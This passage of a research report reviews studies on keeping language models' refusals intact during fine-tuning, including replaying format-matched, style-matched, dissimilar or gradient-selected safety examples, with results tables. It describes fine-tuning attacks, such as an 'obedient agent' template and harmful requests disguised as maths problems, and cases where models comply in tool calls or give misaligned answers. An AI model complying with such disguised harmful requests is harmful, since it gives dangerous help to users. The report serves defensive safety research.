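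Eiras and colleagues then altered the format, as a malicious customer of a commercial fine-tuning service might. They tried a template that casts the model as an "absolutely obedient agent", used a language model to turn each question into a command with a full-sentence answer, and combined the two. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at most 0.61% of the resulting examples in any dataset.

The main comparison used a mixing rate of 50% safety data. It gave these attack success rates on AdvBench, in per cent, for three of the tasks:

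| Task and format | No safety examples | Ordinary | Format-matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, obedient agent | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| HellaSwag, commands | 5.19 | 2.12 | 0.19 |
| HellaSwag, both | 84.42 | 63.46 | 0.00 |
| MMLU, obedient agent | 3.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MMLU, commands | 13.08 | 13.08 | 0.00 |
| MMLU, both | 51.92 | 5.58 | 0.19 |
| PIQA, obedient agent | 8.27 | 25.19 | 0.19 |
| PIQA, commands | 64.42 | 42.88 | 0.19 |
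| PIQA, both | 79.81 | 77.12 | 0.19 |

(HellaSwag and PIQA ask for the best completion of a text, and MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam.)

A few format-matched examples almost eliminated harmful answers. On PIQA, a mixing rate of 1% usually brought the attack success rate below 5%. With both alterations combined, ordinary examples left it above 40% at every rate up to 50%. No selection rule based on harm categories came close to beating a random set fifty times as large. Results were similar for GPT-3.5 on PIQA at a mixing rate of 10%. With the obedient-agent template, its attack success rate was 55.96% without safety examples, 23.85% with ordinary ones and 0% with matched ones.

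But this advantage appears only when somebody has tampered with the task data. With the usual formats, matching may even have made the model less safe. After training on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA with ordinary safety examples, Llama 2 had attack success rates of 0%, 3% and 3% on a second test set, Harmful Questions. With matched examples, the rates were 19%, 9% and 11%, so a developer with untampered data would have done better to leave the safety examples as they were. The paper gives no error bars, and Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found surprisingly large swings in safety scores after trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. Still, the rates were higher with matched examples on all three tasks.

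The cost in task accuracy was small in the usual formats:

| Task | No safety examples | Ordinary | Format-matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 93.63% | 92.14% | 91.93% |
| MMLU | 54.99% | 53.15% | 53.12% |
| PIQA | 81.18% | 82.21% | 80.58% |

Accuracy fell more in some altered formats. When PIQA was written as commands, it fell from 75.67% to 57.92% with ordinary safety examples and to 63.93% with matched ones. Models trained with matched examples also tended to refuse more harmless XSTest prompts than those trained with ordinary ones, though fewer than the original Llama 2, which refused 78%.

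### Harmful requests inside maths problems

The maths experiment by Lyu and colleagues shows that the problem can arise for an honest developer, since nobody had tampered with the task data, GSM8K. The model trained for six epochs on GSM8K and for one on the ordinary safety examples. Their GSM-Danger set contains 100 harmful requests written in the style of maths problems. One starts with the price of beer for a party and ends by asking for a post that invites friends to a drunk-driving competition.

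They repeated the experiment with three prompt templates, the fixed text that surrounds every user message. One contained only the usual chat markers, another added the standard Alpaca instructions, and the third added a safety prompt telling the model to be helpful but safe. Each model here used the same template in training and testing, and the figures are attack success rates in per cent:

| Template and test | Original model | After maths | After maths and safety examples |
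|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, DirectHarm4 | 2.75 | 11.00 | 0.25 |
| Alpaca, DirectHarm4 | 4.75 | 46.42 | 1.25 |
| Safety prompt, DirectHarm4 | 0.75 | 15.75 | 2.50 |
| Plain, GSM-Danger | 4 | 22 | 14 |
| Alpaca, GSM-Danger | 4 | 41 | 13 |
| Safety prompt, GSM-Danger | 0 | 38 | 12 |

Safety examples kept harmful answers to ordinary requests rare with all three templates. On GSM-Danger, they undid only part of the increase in harmful answers caused by fine-tuning, between 44% and 76%.

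Changing the template had a larger effect. Lyu and colleagues recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one when the model is in use. With plain chat markers in training and the safety prompt in testing, the attack success rate on GSM-Danger was 5% without safety examples and 4% with them. This combination scored 30.00% on GSM8K, compared with 33.39% for plain markers in both training and testing, so the gain in maths was smaller.

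Some of the benefit comes from the safety prompt and some from the mismatch between training and testing. A model trained and tested with the safety prompt did much worse, which suggests that training taught it to comply when that prompt is present. But mismatch doesn't always make a model safer. When tested with the Alpaca template, the model trained with plain markers complied with 52% of the GSM-Danger requests, compared with 41% for the model trained with Alpaca.

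### Whether refusal becomes tied to a format

Both experiments fit the idea that a model may learn to refuse in one format and comply in another. The training mixture can contain four kinds of request:

| | Ordinary wording | Task format |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Usually absent | Task data: answer |
| Harmful | Ordinary safety examples: refuse | Format-matched safety examples: refuse |

A model fine-tuned on task data and ordinary safety examples can reach a low loss in two ways. It can refuse whatever is harmful, or it can answer everything in the task format and refuse everything else. Both rules fit the data equally well, but they differ on harmful requests in the task format. Only safety examples written in that format show the model how to respond to those requests. If the model learns the format rule, replay protects only against harmful requests in the formats that the replayed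 examples use.

The oddest results from Eiras and colleagues support this. On PIQA with the obedient-agent template, ordinary refusals raised the attack success rate from 8.27% to 25.19%. On a version of PIQA that mixed all three altered formats, ordinary refusals raised it from 7.50% to 27.88%, while matched refusals lowered it to 0%. If ordinary refusals were merely too weak, they should have made no difference. The increase makes more sense if the contrast between the two formats taught the model to comply in the task's format, although chance could also explain it.

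A strict version of the idea can't be right, however. When Llama 3 8B trained on PIQA phrased as commands, ordinary refusals lowered the attack success rate from 64.04% to 7.69%. They also gave Lyu and colleagues' models partial protection on GSM-Danger. These models had learned to refuse before fine-tuning, so they started with something close to the harm rule, and a few refusal examples in any format may help preserve it.

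GSM-Danger is also a poor test of format alone. Its requests are long and indirect as well as mathematical, and all 100 end with essentially the same harmful request. Lyu and colleagues didn't test that request in an equally long story with no maths, which would be a useful control. If the fine-tuned model complied just as often, the cause would be indirectness, not the task's format. The idea that format matters would also be weaker if ordinary refusals protected against harmful requests in the task's format as well as the same number of matched refusals did, or if refusals in one unusual format protected equally well in all the others.

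### Tests on newer models

Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests in *When Style Breaks Safety*, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on harmless requests for lists or poems and then testing it on harmful requests in several styles. Harmful answers increased in every style, but most when the test style matched the training style. Requests for lists that were worded differently had a similar effect, so the model was responding to more than a fixed phrase.

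They then added 50 safety examples to 10,000 task examples in a single style. Their own method, SafeStyle, put the style into each safety request, for instance by opening it with "Write a poem to". The table gives the change in attack success rate, in percentage points, on harmful requests in the training style:

| Model and style | No safety examples | Ordinary | Eiras and colleagues' rewriting | SafeStyle |
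|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, poem | +29.1 | +8.0 | +6.6 | −5.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, legal | +70.5 | +44.5 | +43.6 | −6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | +22.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, legal | +56.7 | +9.6 | +8.6 | −8.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, poem | +28.2 | +19.4 | +14.8 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, legal | +43.7 | +5.8 | +4.6 | −4.7 |

This is the best evidence that matching the format helps when the task data are honest. Yet the rewritten examples from Eiras and colleagues worked about as well as ordinary safety examples. Perhaps a language model that imitates a few samples doesn't always reproduce the feature that matters, whereas SafeStyle always inserts it. Xiao and colleagues did not compare the 50 matched examples with a larger ordinary set, so we can't tell from their results how many ordinary examples would work as well.

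SafeStyle's advantage was also smaller on realistic data. After training on Dolly or Alpaca, which contain many styles, its attack success rates were only about 1 to 6 points lower than those with ordinary safety examples. Matching the style of the task data probably matters most when the task examples all look alike.

Training Llama 3.1 on legal documents without safety examples lowered its safety by an average of 56.3 points across six styles, so the damage wasn't confined to legal requests. The drop was 1.5 points with SafeStyle and 0.9 with ordinary safety examples. Fifty refusals in either wording were enough to protect the model broadly, and the legal wording added a lot only for harmful requests in the legal style.

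Xiao and colleagues also retested the advice to add a safety prompt only after fine-tuning. It helped Llama 3.1 but barely helped Qwen2.5 3B, whose attack success rate on news-style requests rose by 40.5 points with the safety prompt and 39.7 without any defence. Using a safety prompt only during training can also help. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave a small reasoning model safety training with a safety prompt and still measured less unsafe output when they tested it without the prompt.

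The retest by Zhang and colleagues also included rewriting, with Llama 2 13B as the rewriter. It led to a lower average attack success rate than random selection for all three models and both candidate pools:

| Pool and model | Random | Rewritten | Stratified refusals | DataRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, Llama 3 | 7.50% | 6.07% | 6.04% | 4.31% |
| Aegis, Qwen2.5 | 13.77% | 9.59% | 5.65% | 4.64% |
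| Aegis, Mistral | 37.77% | 30.14% | 32.90% | 29.96% |
| BeaverTails, Llama 3 | 59.23% | 20.46% | 27.89% | 13.70% |
| BeaverTails, Qwen2.5 | 50.08% | 17.69% | 22.65% | 12.29% |
| BeaverTails, Mistral | 88.31% | 72.59% | 71.72% | 62.43% |

Choosing refusals from each harm category worked about as well as rewriting, and DataRx did better than both. The large gains on BeaverTails may come from the rewriting model replacing bad answers with refusals. The harmful test requests came from standard collections and were not written in the task's format, so this retest leaves out the case where matching the format should help most.

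Format-matched refusals can also teach a model the opposite mistake, refusing everything in that format. In a small trial, *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) found that training only on refusals of harmful multiple-choice questions made a model refuse harmless ones too. Adding matched harmless questions solved the problem and kept the gain in safety. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that an 8B model trained on refusals of jailbreak-style prompts refused 74% to 84% of harmless prompts with the same framing, but only 32% to 36% of plain harmless ones. In replay, the task data already supply harmless examples in the task format, which may be why matched refusals reduce task accuracy so little.

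An experiment that didn't involve replay makes it plausible that format can influence behaviour this strongly. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good chat answers. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. The comparison is loose because the code in their task data was itself insecure.

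Fine-tuning may also leave the model's ability to recognise harm largely intact. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), 84 of 138 harmless fine-tuning runs on newer models raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points, yet simple classifiers could still detect harmfulness from the models' activations. If fine-tuning weakens the link between recognising harm and refusing, the format of a request could easily affect whether the model refuses a request it recognises as harmful.

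Even without fine-tuning, some models that refuse an unsafe request in chat will carry it out through a tool call. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts and found that, in the worst cases, this happened with 66% of the requests that the model had refused in chat. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that much of the change appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone tells the model to use it. A developer who fine-tunes such a model on tool calls may therefore need to replay refusals with tools present, since replaying only plain chat refusals might leave tool calls, the most dangerous format, unprotected.

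## Safety data that resemble the task data inside the model

A model may produce similar activations for two examples even if they share no template or phrasing. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports that safety training lasts longer when its data and the later task data produce dissimilar activations. This seems to conflict with the evidence for format-matched refusals, but the paper is about choosing data for a model's original safety training, not for replay, and the best choice for one may be a poor choice for the other.

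Their idea came from an experiment on task data. Earlier work by Luxi He and colleagues had found that the Alpaca examples closest to harmful data were mostly requests for lists. Hsiung and colleagues sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters by the activations of Llama-2-7b-Chat and fine-tuned the model on 100 examples from a cluster of list requests, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". The share of harmful answers was about 16 percentage points higher than after training on the 100 examples closest to harmful data. They concluded that a model overfits to uniform data and loses its safety training in the process, and they suspected that overlap between the safety data and the task might matter too. (They didn't try 100 random Alpaca examples, so this result is only a hint.)

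### How the similarity score works

The candidate pool was 7,774 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, with new answers from Llama-2-7b-Chat. To compare these examples with a task, the researchers needed a model that could follow instructions but had no safety training. They made one by fine-tuning the Llama 2 base model on UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations.

They ran every example through this model, request and answer together, and kept the final hidden state of the answer's last token, which is the vector the model would use to predict the next token. A safety example's score is the average cosine similarity between its vector and those of the task examples.

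The 1,000 or 5,000 examples with the highest scores form the similar set, and the same number with the lowest scores form the dissimilar set. A random set of equal size serves as the comparison.

The last token's hidden state is a convenient choice because it can draw on all the text before it. But it may reflect how an answer ends more than what the answer is about. A later version of *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* acknowledges that the scores could change with a different layer or prompt.

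The larger sets also overlap. With only 7,774 examples to rank, the top 5,000 and the bottom 5,000 share 2,226, so the similar and dissimilar sets differ in just over half of their examples.

For each set, the researchers trained the Llama 2 7B base model on 52,000 UltraChat conversations mixed with the chosen safety examples. They then fine-tuned the result on one of four tasks:

- Alpaca.
- SAMSum, about 16,000 chat conversations with summaries.
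- The 100 list requests from the clustering experiment.
- "Pure Bad", 100 harmful requests with harmful answers.

They repeated the fine-tuning with safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues making up 3% of the data for Alpaca and SAMSum and 10% for the two small sets. This part is replay, but they didn't choose the examples by similarity.

### Results with 5,000 safety examples

The harmfulness score here is the percentage of unsafe answers to HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests by Qi and colleagues, with a classifier as the grader:

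| Task | Replay | Similar | Random | Dissimilar | All 7,774 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | | 7.00 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| Alpaca | No | 44.67 | 41.33 | 39.67 | 32.33 |
| Alpaca | Yes | 27.67 | 23.00 | 17.33 | 21.67 |
| SAMSum | No | 39.00 | 36.67 | 35.67 | 29.67 |
| SAMSum | Yes | 4.33 | 3.33 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| Lists | No | 74.33 | 72.67 | 71.67 | 69.67 |
| Lists | Yes | 69.67 | 66.00 | 58.67 | 60.67 |
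| Pure Bad | No | 67.00 | 66.67 | 69.67 | 64.00 |
| Pure Bad | Yes | 46.67 | 45.00 | 40.67 | 44.33 |

The similar, random and dissimilar sets made the model about equally safe at first, so the later gaps come from differences in how well the safety training lasted. The paper's headline reduction of up to 10.33 points is the gap between similar and dissimilar data for Alpaca with replay. The reduction was 5.67 points compared with random data.

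Without replay, the dissimilar set beat the random one by an average of only 0.2 points over the four tasks, partly because it did worse on Pure Bad, with 69.67% against the random set's 66.67%. With replay, the average advantage was 4.7 points. Hsiung and colleagues do not explain why replay increases the advantage. Perhaps the replayed examples protect the refusals that the dissimilar set leaves weak.

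It is hard to know how much of this is noise, because the paper gives no error bars. The scores are consistent with a test of 300 requests, in which case the 5.67-point difference would be 17 answers and the reversal on Pure Bad would be nine. The paper also seems to use the same random set of each size for all four tasks, so one unrepresentative set could have skewed the comparisons on all four.

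The direction of the effect is quite consistent, though. Counting both set sizes and a further defence that ties a secret trigger to safe answers, the dissimilar set beat the random one in 21 of 24 comparisons on Llama 2 7B, with two ties. These comparisons aren't independent, because several of them start from the same safety-trained model. But Hsiung and colleagues also tested Llama 2 13B and two Gemma 2 models without replay, and the later version of their paper adds Qwen3 0.6B. The dissimilar set did better in all 28 comparisons on these models. The harmfulness scores for the two ordinary tasks with 5,000 safety examples were:

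| Model and task | Similar | Random | Dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, Alpaca | 52.84% | 53.33% | 48.67% |
| Llama 2 13B, SAMSum | 80.33% | 76.33% | 70.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Alpaca | 76.00% | 71.00% | 68.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAMSum | 81.67% | 79.67% | 76.67% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Alpaca | 65.67% | 66.33% | 63.00% |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAMSum | 64.67% | 63.67% | 58.33% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, Alpaca | 72.7% | 73.7% | 70.3% |
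| Qwen3 0.6B, SAMSum | 53.7% | 51.3% | 49.3% |

Some of these gaps existed before fine-tuning. Llama 2 13B started at 16.67% with similar data but 10.33% with dissimilar data, so part of the later difference does not reflect durability. Qwen3 provides clearer evidence of durability because it started out less safe with dissimilar data than with random data (12.3% against 9.3%) but still ended up safer on all four tasks.

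Using more safety examples usually helped more than choosing them better. On Llama 2 7B, 1,000 examples dissimilar to the task data never beat 5,000 random ones. Without replay, the full pool of 7,774 also beat the 5,000 dissimilar examples on every task. With replay, however, the 5,000 dissimilar examples did slightly better than the full pool on all four tasks, by 0.7 to 4.3 points. If that result holds up, leaving out the 2,774 examples most similar to the task data can help, which would be more surprising than a win over a random set of equal size.

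Hsiung and colleagues found no consistent drop in the quality of ordinary answers, but they didn't measure over-refusal. A dissimilar set might therefore succeed partly because the model refuses more requests of all kinds.

### A contrary result on BeaverTails

In *Pharmacist*, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025) compared the same rule, which they called TaskVary, with their own selector. They trained base models on safety data alone for 20 epochs, then fine-tuned them on 1,000 examples, mostly school maths problems from GSM8K. To imitate an attack, they replaced up to 30% of these examples with harmful ones.

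They worked with two pools. One was a BeaverTails set of 11,604 examples, from which each rule picked 5,000. The other was RepNoise-Refusal, with 5,018 examples, from which each rule picked 2,500. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers from Llama 2 7B to 1,000 BeaverTails test requests:

| Harmful share of task data | BeaverTails, random | BeaverTails, dissimilar | RepNoise-Refusal, random | RepNoise-Refusal, dissimilar |
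|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59.70 | 76.00 | 3.40 | 4.90 |
| 5% | 64.20 | 75.70 | 17.40 | 15.70 |
| 10% | 65.10 | 78.20 | 26.50 | 23.20 |
| 20% | 67.90 | 77.30 | 43.70 | 45.20 |
| 30% | 68.70 | 76.40 | 56.60 | 57.40 |
| Average | 65.12 | 76.72 | 29.52 | 29.28 |

On BeaverTails, the dissimilar examples did much worse than random ones. The gap was 13.5 points on both Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, and it also appeared on Llama when the task was classifying news articles or sentence sentiment. It was too large and consistent to be chance. On RepNoise-Refusal, the selection rule made no difference on average.

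### Why the two studies disagree

The model trained on dissimilar BeaverTails examples gave unsafe answers to about 76% of requests, whether 0% or 30% of the task data was harmful. Those examples probably never taught the model to refuse. If they had, clean maths problems would be unlikely to have erased that training so completely, because the model trained on dissimilar examples from RepNoise-Refusal scored only 4.9% after the same maths. Liu and colleagues report scores only after fine-tuning, but a score from just before it would show whether this explanation is right.

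Poor answers in the pool could explain such a failure. Even after training on all 11,604 BeaverTails examples and then on clean maths, the model answered 57.5% of the requests unsafely. Hsiung and colleagues also took their prompts from BeaverTails, but they replaced the answers with ones from Llama-2-7b-Chat. Training on their full pool lowered the score to 3.33%, measured before fine-tuning. In their replay experiments, Pham and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found that unfiltered BeaverTails answers are much less useful than refusals and can make a model less safe.

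A selection rule that happens to favour compliant answers will do badly on a pool that mixes them with refusals, even if it works well on clean data. It isn't obvious why the examples least like maths problems should include more compliant answers, but counting the refusals in each selected set would quickly show whether they do. A stronger test would give every request the same one-sentence refusal, as Zhang and colleagues did when they compared easy and hard requests, and then repeat the training. If the dissimilar set still did 10 points worse than the random one, poor answers would not be the cause.

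Liu and colleagues blame the rule itself, writing that dissimilarity alone is insufficient for complex datasets. One possible reason is that the least similar examples cover too narrow a range of harms, such as insults but not fraud. If narrowness alone were the problem, it should have hurt Hsiung and colleagues' results more, because they kept as little as 13% of their pool while Liu and colleagues kept 43% of theirs. Yet Hsiung and colleagues still did at least as well as random selection on every task. Narrowness also did no harm on RepNoise-Refusal, where the rule kept half of the pool.

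The two teams may also have measured similarity differently. Liu and colleagues needed about 20 seconds and 0.73 GB of graphics memory to select examples by this rule. A model with 7 billion parameters normally needs around 14 GB, so they probably used a small embedding model or activations they had already stored. A small embedding model might sort examples mainly by topic, whereas the last hidden state of a large chat model could also reflect the type of answer. This difference might explain how bad answers ended up in the selected set, but it can't be the whole explanation if the same measure did no damage on RepNoise-Refusal.

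Poor answers therefore seem the most likely cause. If so, the worst result doesn't count against the rule, but the case for the rule is still not very strong, because on pools of proper refusals, dissimilar data gave a modest advantage in one study and none in the other.

### Whether the rule should carry over to replay

Both studies chose the data that first taught the model to refuse. The rule is hard to apply at that stage because the company doing the safety training seldom knows what its customers will fine-tune on later. Hsiung and colleagues propose that the company keep several models trained on different safety data and give each customer the one whose safety data least resemble the customer's task. Their safety training took about ten hours on eight graphics processors for each 7B model, so this would be expensive at the scale of a commercial model. In replay, the developer already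 has the task data and could rank a pool of refusals quickly.

But a simple calculation suggests that the best replay examples may be the similar ones. At its last layer, a model multiplies a hidden state $h$ by a weight matrix $W$ to get a score for each possible next token. Suppose that training takes one step on a task example with hidden state $h$ and correct next token $y$. The gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is $(p-e_y)h^{\top}$, where $p$ is the list of predicted probabilities and $e_y$ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. With learning rate $\eta$, the scores for a safety example with hidden state $s$ change by

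$$\Delta(Ws)=\eta\,(e_y-p)\,(h\cdot s)$$

The size of the change depends on the dot product $h\cdot s$. If the two hidden states are at right angles, the step leaves the safety example's scores alone. If they point in similar directions, a step that makes a helpful answer more likely on the task also pushes the safety example towards the same tokens. (Real fine-tuning changes the other layers too, and with them the hidden states, so this is only a rough guide.)

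This is consistent with the result of Hsiung and colleagues. During fine-tuning, a model should better retain refusals that overlap little with the task, so it should stay safer if its safety training consists of such refusals.

For replay, however, the same formula favours refusals that resemble the task data. A training step on a refusal has its largest effect on inputs whose hidden states overlap with those of the refusal. Replaying a similar refusal would therefore strengthen the behaviour that training on the task damages, while a dissimilar one would mostly strengthen behaviour that the task would hardly disturb. The results for SafeStyle, which gives each refusal the style of the task, are consistent with this, at least for harmful requests in that style. Similar refusals might also interfere more with learning the task, because training on them has a larger effect on task inputs.

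There is little direct evidence on whether to replay safety examples that resemble the task data inside the model. Hsiung and colleagues varied the original safety data but held the replay examples fixed, so their results don't show which refusals to replay. Zhang and colleagues chose replay examples using hidden states, but their method, DataRx, doesn't use the task data. In an ablation with 100 examples, they ranked candidates only by how strongly the safe answer resembled a refusal inside the model. Subtracting the score of the model's own answer, as DataRx does, worked better for all three models and both candidate pools. With Aegis examples, for instance, it lowered Llama 3's attack success rate from 3.36% to 0.67%. The gap between the safe answer and the model's own was therefore a better guide than the strength of the refusal alone, but the ablation didn't test similarity to the task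 data.

Outside safety, some replay methods do take the task into account. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026), a survey of continual learning, describes a method called InsCL that adjusts the share of replayed data according to how similar the tasks are. InsCL then picks the individual examples by their quality and diversity.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to the missing comparison in *Two to Tango*, though they measured agreement between gradients and added the gradient of the chosen safety examples to each task update. With Llama 3 8B, the safety scores (higher is safer) were 83.86% for examples that agreed with the task, 81.71% for random examples, and 87.98% for poorly preserved examples that conflicted with the task. They also cite SPARD, a defence whose title mentions "relevance–diversity data selection", so other researchers may already be choosing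 safety data by a measure similar to overlap.

A direct test would be fairly easy. Using one safety-trained model and a pool of clean refusals, it would compare replaying the 100 refusals most similar to the task with replaying the 100 least similar and several random sets of 100 and 200. The test requests would need to include some that resemble the task, where the calculation predicts the largest benefit, and some harmless ones to catch over-refusal. Even if the most similar refusals worked best, overlap would still be a crude score. It indicates how strongly two examples affect each other, but whether training on one helps or harms the other also depends on their answers, which the cosine similarity of hidden states captures only indirectly.

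## Gradient scores for finding the safety examples that a new task damages most

Unlike the overlap between hidden states, gradients directly estimate whether training on one example helps or harms another. A developer could compare the gradient of each refusal in the candidate pool with the gradient of the task data, then replay the refusals that training on the new task would damage most.

Little of the evidence for this idea comes from safety examples. Two studies of replay used small image classifiers, and a third used language models but no refusals. Four more studies used gradients to filter the task data rather than to choose examples for replay. Chen and colleagues came closest to testing the idea directly, by choosing safety examples based on their conflict with the task.

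### Deriving the rule

Let $g_z$ be the gradient of the loss on a safety example *z*. If the weights change by a small amount *d*, the loss on *z* changes by about $g_z\cdot d$. A training step of size *h* on the task data moves the weights by $-h\,g_T$, where $g_T$ is the gradient of the task loss. The loss on the safety example therefore changes by

$$\ell_z(\theta-h\,g_T)-\ell_z(\theta)\approx -h\,(g_z\cdot g_T)$$

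Learning the task makes the refusal more likely if the dot product is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the developer has held another harmful request and its refusal, *v*, out of training. By the same reasoning, a replay step on *z* changes the loss on *v* by about $-h\,(g_z\cdot g_v)$, so replaying *z* reduces the loss on *v* in proportion to the dot product of their gradients.

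Now take a model with only two weights, a step size of 0.1, a task gradient of (2, 1) and a held-out refusal *v* with gradient (−1, −2). The pool contains three candidates:

| Candidate | Gradient | Its own loss after a task step | Loss on *v* after replaying it | Task loss after replaying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−3, 1) | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| B | (1, 2) | −0.4 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| C | (0, −3) | +0.3 | −0.6 | +0.3 |

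For A, the product with the task gradient is −3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = −5, so the task step raises its loss by 0.5, making A the most damaged candidate. But the task step also raises the loss on *v* by 0.4, and replaying A recovers only 0.1 of that, while replaying C recovers more than the full 0.4. The most damaged example is therefore not always the most helpful one to replay, even when the gradients of the task and *v* point in nearly opposite directions, as they do here (their cosine similarity is −0.8). The two would match more often if nearly all refusals had gradients along one shared direction, which is possible if safety gradients have low-rank structure.

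The last column follows from the symmetry of the dot product. If a task step damages a refusal, replaying that refusal sets back the task by the same amount. The most damaged refusals are therefore also the ones whose replay interferes most with learning the task, at least over a single step.

A developer can find the most damaged examples with only the pool and the task data, but finding the most helpful ones also requires held-out harmful requests that resemble those the model will receive in use.

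Both rules rest on an approximation for one small step, while fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands. Influence functions refine the estimate by accounting for the curvature of the loss, but they still describe the model at a particular point in training. There are other reasons for doubt that have more to do with refusals:

- A refusal that the model already gives with near certainty has a gradient close to zero. The score will rank it as undamaged even if it wears away later. A raw gradient score is therefore partly a measure of which refusals are already weak. That may be no bad thing, since Zhang and colleagues found that refusals the model didn't already give were the better ones to replay.
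- The loss measures the probability of one exact answer. It can rise because the task has changed how the model words its refusals, without making the model any more willing to comply.
- Short answers tend to have large gradients, and refusals are often short. A developer who doesn't correct for this may end up replaying the shortest refusals in the pool.

### Replaying what the new data damage

In *Online Continual Learning with Maximally Interfered Retrieval*, Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues (2019) tested the "most damaged" rule on image classifiers that learn several tasks in a row and see each image once. At each step, the classifier receives ten new images. The method makes a trial update on them and measures how much the loss rises on each of 50 images drawn at random from a memory of earlier tasks. It then undoes the trial update and trains on the new images together with the ten stored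 images whose loss rose most.

Because it measures the change in loss after a trial step, the method needs no gradient for each stored image. To first order, the ranking is the same as the ranking by dot product. The comparison method replayed ten stored images at random. Forgetting in the following table is the loss of accuracy on earlier tasks, so lower is better:

| Data and images stored per class | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, most damaged | Forgetting, random | Forgetting, most damaged |
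|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 50 | 82.1% ± 1.5 | 87.6% ± 0.7 | 15.0 | 7.0 |
| Digits with scrambled pixels, 50 | 78.9% ± 0.6 | 80.1% ± 0.4 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 20 | 27.5% ± 1.2 | 29.8% ± 1.1 | 50.5 | 50.2 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 50 | 33.1% ± 1.7 | 40.0% ± 1.1 | 35.4 | 30.2 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 100 | 41.3% ± 1.9 | 47.6% ± 1.1 | 23.3 | 17.4 |
| MiniImagenet photographs, 100 | 24.7% ± 0.7 | 25.2% ± 0.6 | 23.5 | 18.0 |

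The rule never had lower accuracy than random replay, and on CIFAR-10 its advantage grew once the memory held enough images for it to choose from. With 50 stored photographs per class, it nearly matched random replay with 100 (40.0% against 41.3%). On the handwritten digits, it did as well with 20 stored images per class as random replay did with 100. Both methods replayed ten images at every step, so the rule's saving was in storage. That saving matters little for safety examples, which take up almost no storage.

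In the same year, Aljundi, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning*, used gradients to decide which examples to keep in the memory in the first place. At that point nobody knows what the next task will be, so the method can't look for conflict with it. Instead it starts from the requirement that a future step with gradient *g* should damage none of the earlier examples, which to first order means $g\cdot g_i\ge 0$ for every earlier example *i*. Each stored example rules out half of all possible directions, and the best memory is the one that together rules out the most. Finding it exactly is hard, so the researchers look for the set *M* with the smallest total similarity between gradients:

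$$\min_{M}\ \sum_{i,j\in M}\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert}$$

This method favours variety. If it could keep only two of the three candidates in the example above, it would keep B and C, whose gradients are almost opposite, even though replaying B harms *v*. It would drop A, the one that the task damages most. A developer who already has the task data would be ignoring useful information by choosing this way.

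The reported gains over a random memory are very large, but that memory was a weak baseline. With 300 stored digits, a fast approximate version of the gradient method reached 82.6% accuracy, compared with 37.5% for the random memory. Whenever new images arrived, the random memory kept a random selection of old and new together, so early tasks gradually disappeared. On CIFAR-10, it ended with 849 images from the last of five tasks and only 24 from the first three combined. Reservoir sampling is a fairer comparison because it gives every image seen so far an equal chance of staying. On digit streams in which one task had ten times as many images as each of the others, the gradient method reached 78.0% and reservoir sampling reached 69.1%.

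That 9-point gain is probably a better guide than the 45-point one, because a developer who draws refusals at random from a complete pool doesn't lose early examples, though the draw could still miss rare types of refusal. It is also unclear whether gradients are needed to get variety. On the scrambled digits, clustering images by the network's last-layer features gave 77.8%, about the same as the fast gradient method (77.3%), though clustering by gradients gave 79.7%.

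### Forecasting what a language model will forget

Both image studies used networks far smaller than a language model. *What Will My Model Forget?* (Jin and Ren, 2024) is closer to this report's setting because it used three language models, with 400 million to 3 billion parameters. Jin and Ren corrected the models' mistakes one after another by fine-tuning on each, and measured how many of about 3,600 examples from earlier tasks the models stopped answering correctly. It could be hard to guess from the text which examples would be damaged. In one case, correcting a model's answer to a question about research methods made it misjudge whether two questions about losing weight meant the same thing.

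They considered gradient products too expensive for language models and trained a small forecasting model in their place. It turns each example into a vector, takes the dot product between the vector of the correction and that of an earlier example, and converts the result into a probability of forgetting. It also takes account of how often other corrections had caused the model to forget the same example. The researchers then replayed the examples with a forecast of forgetting. The table gives the percentage fall in correct answers on the earlier examples:

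| Replayed examples | BART0, all weights | FLAN-T5 Large, LoRA | FLAN-T5 Large, all weights | FLAN-T5 3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.27 | 5.46 | 3.30 | 4.38 |
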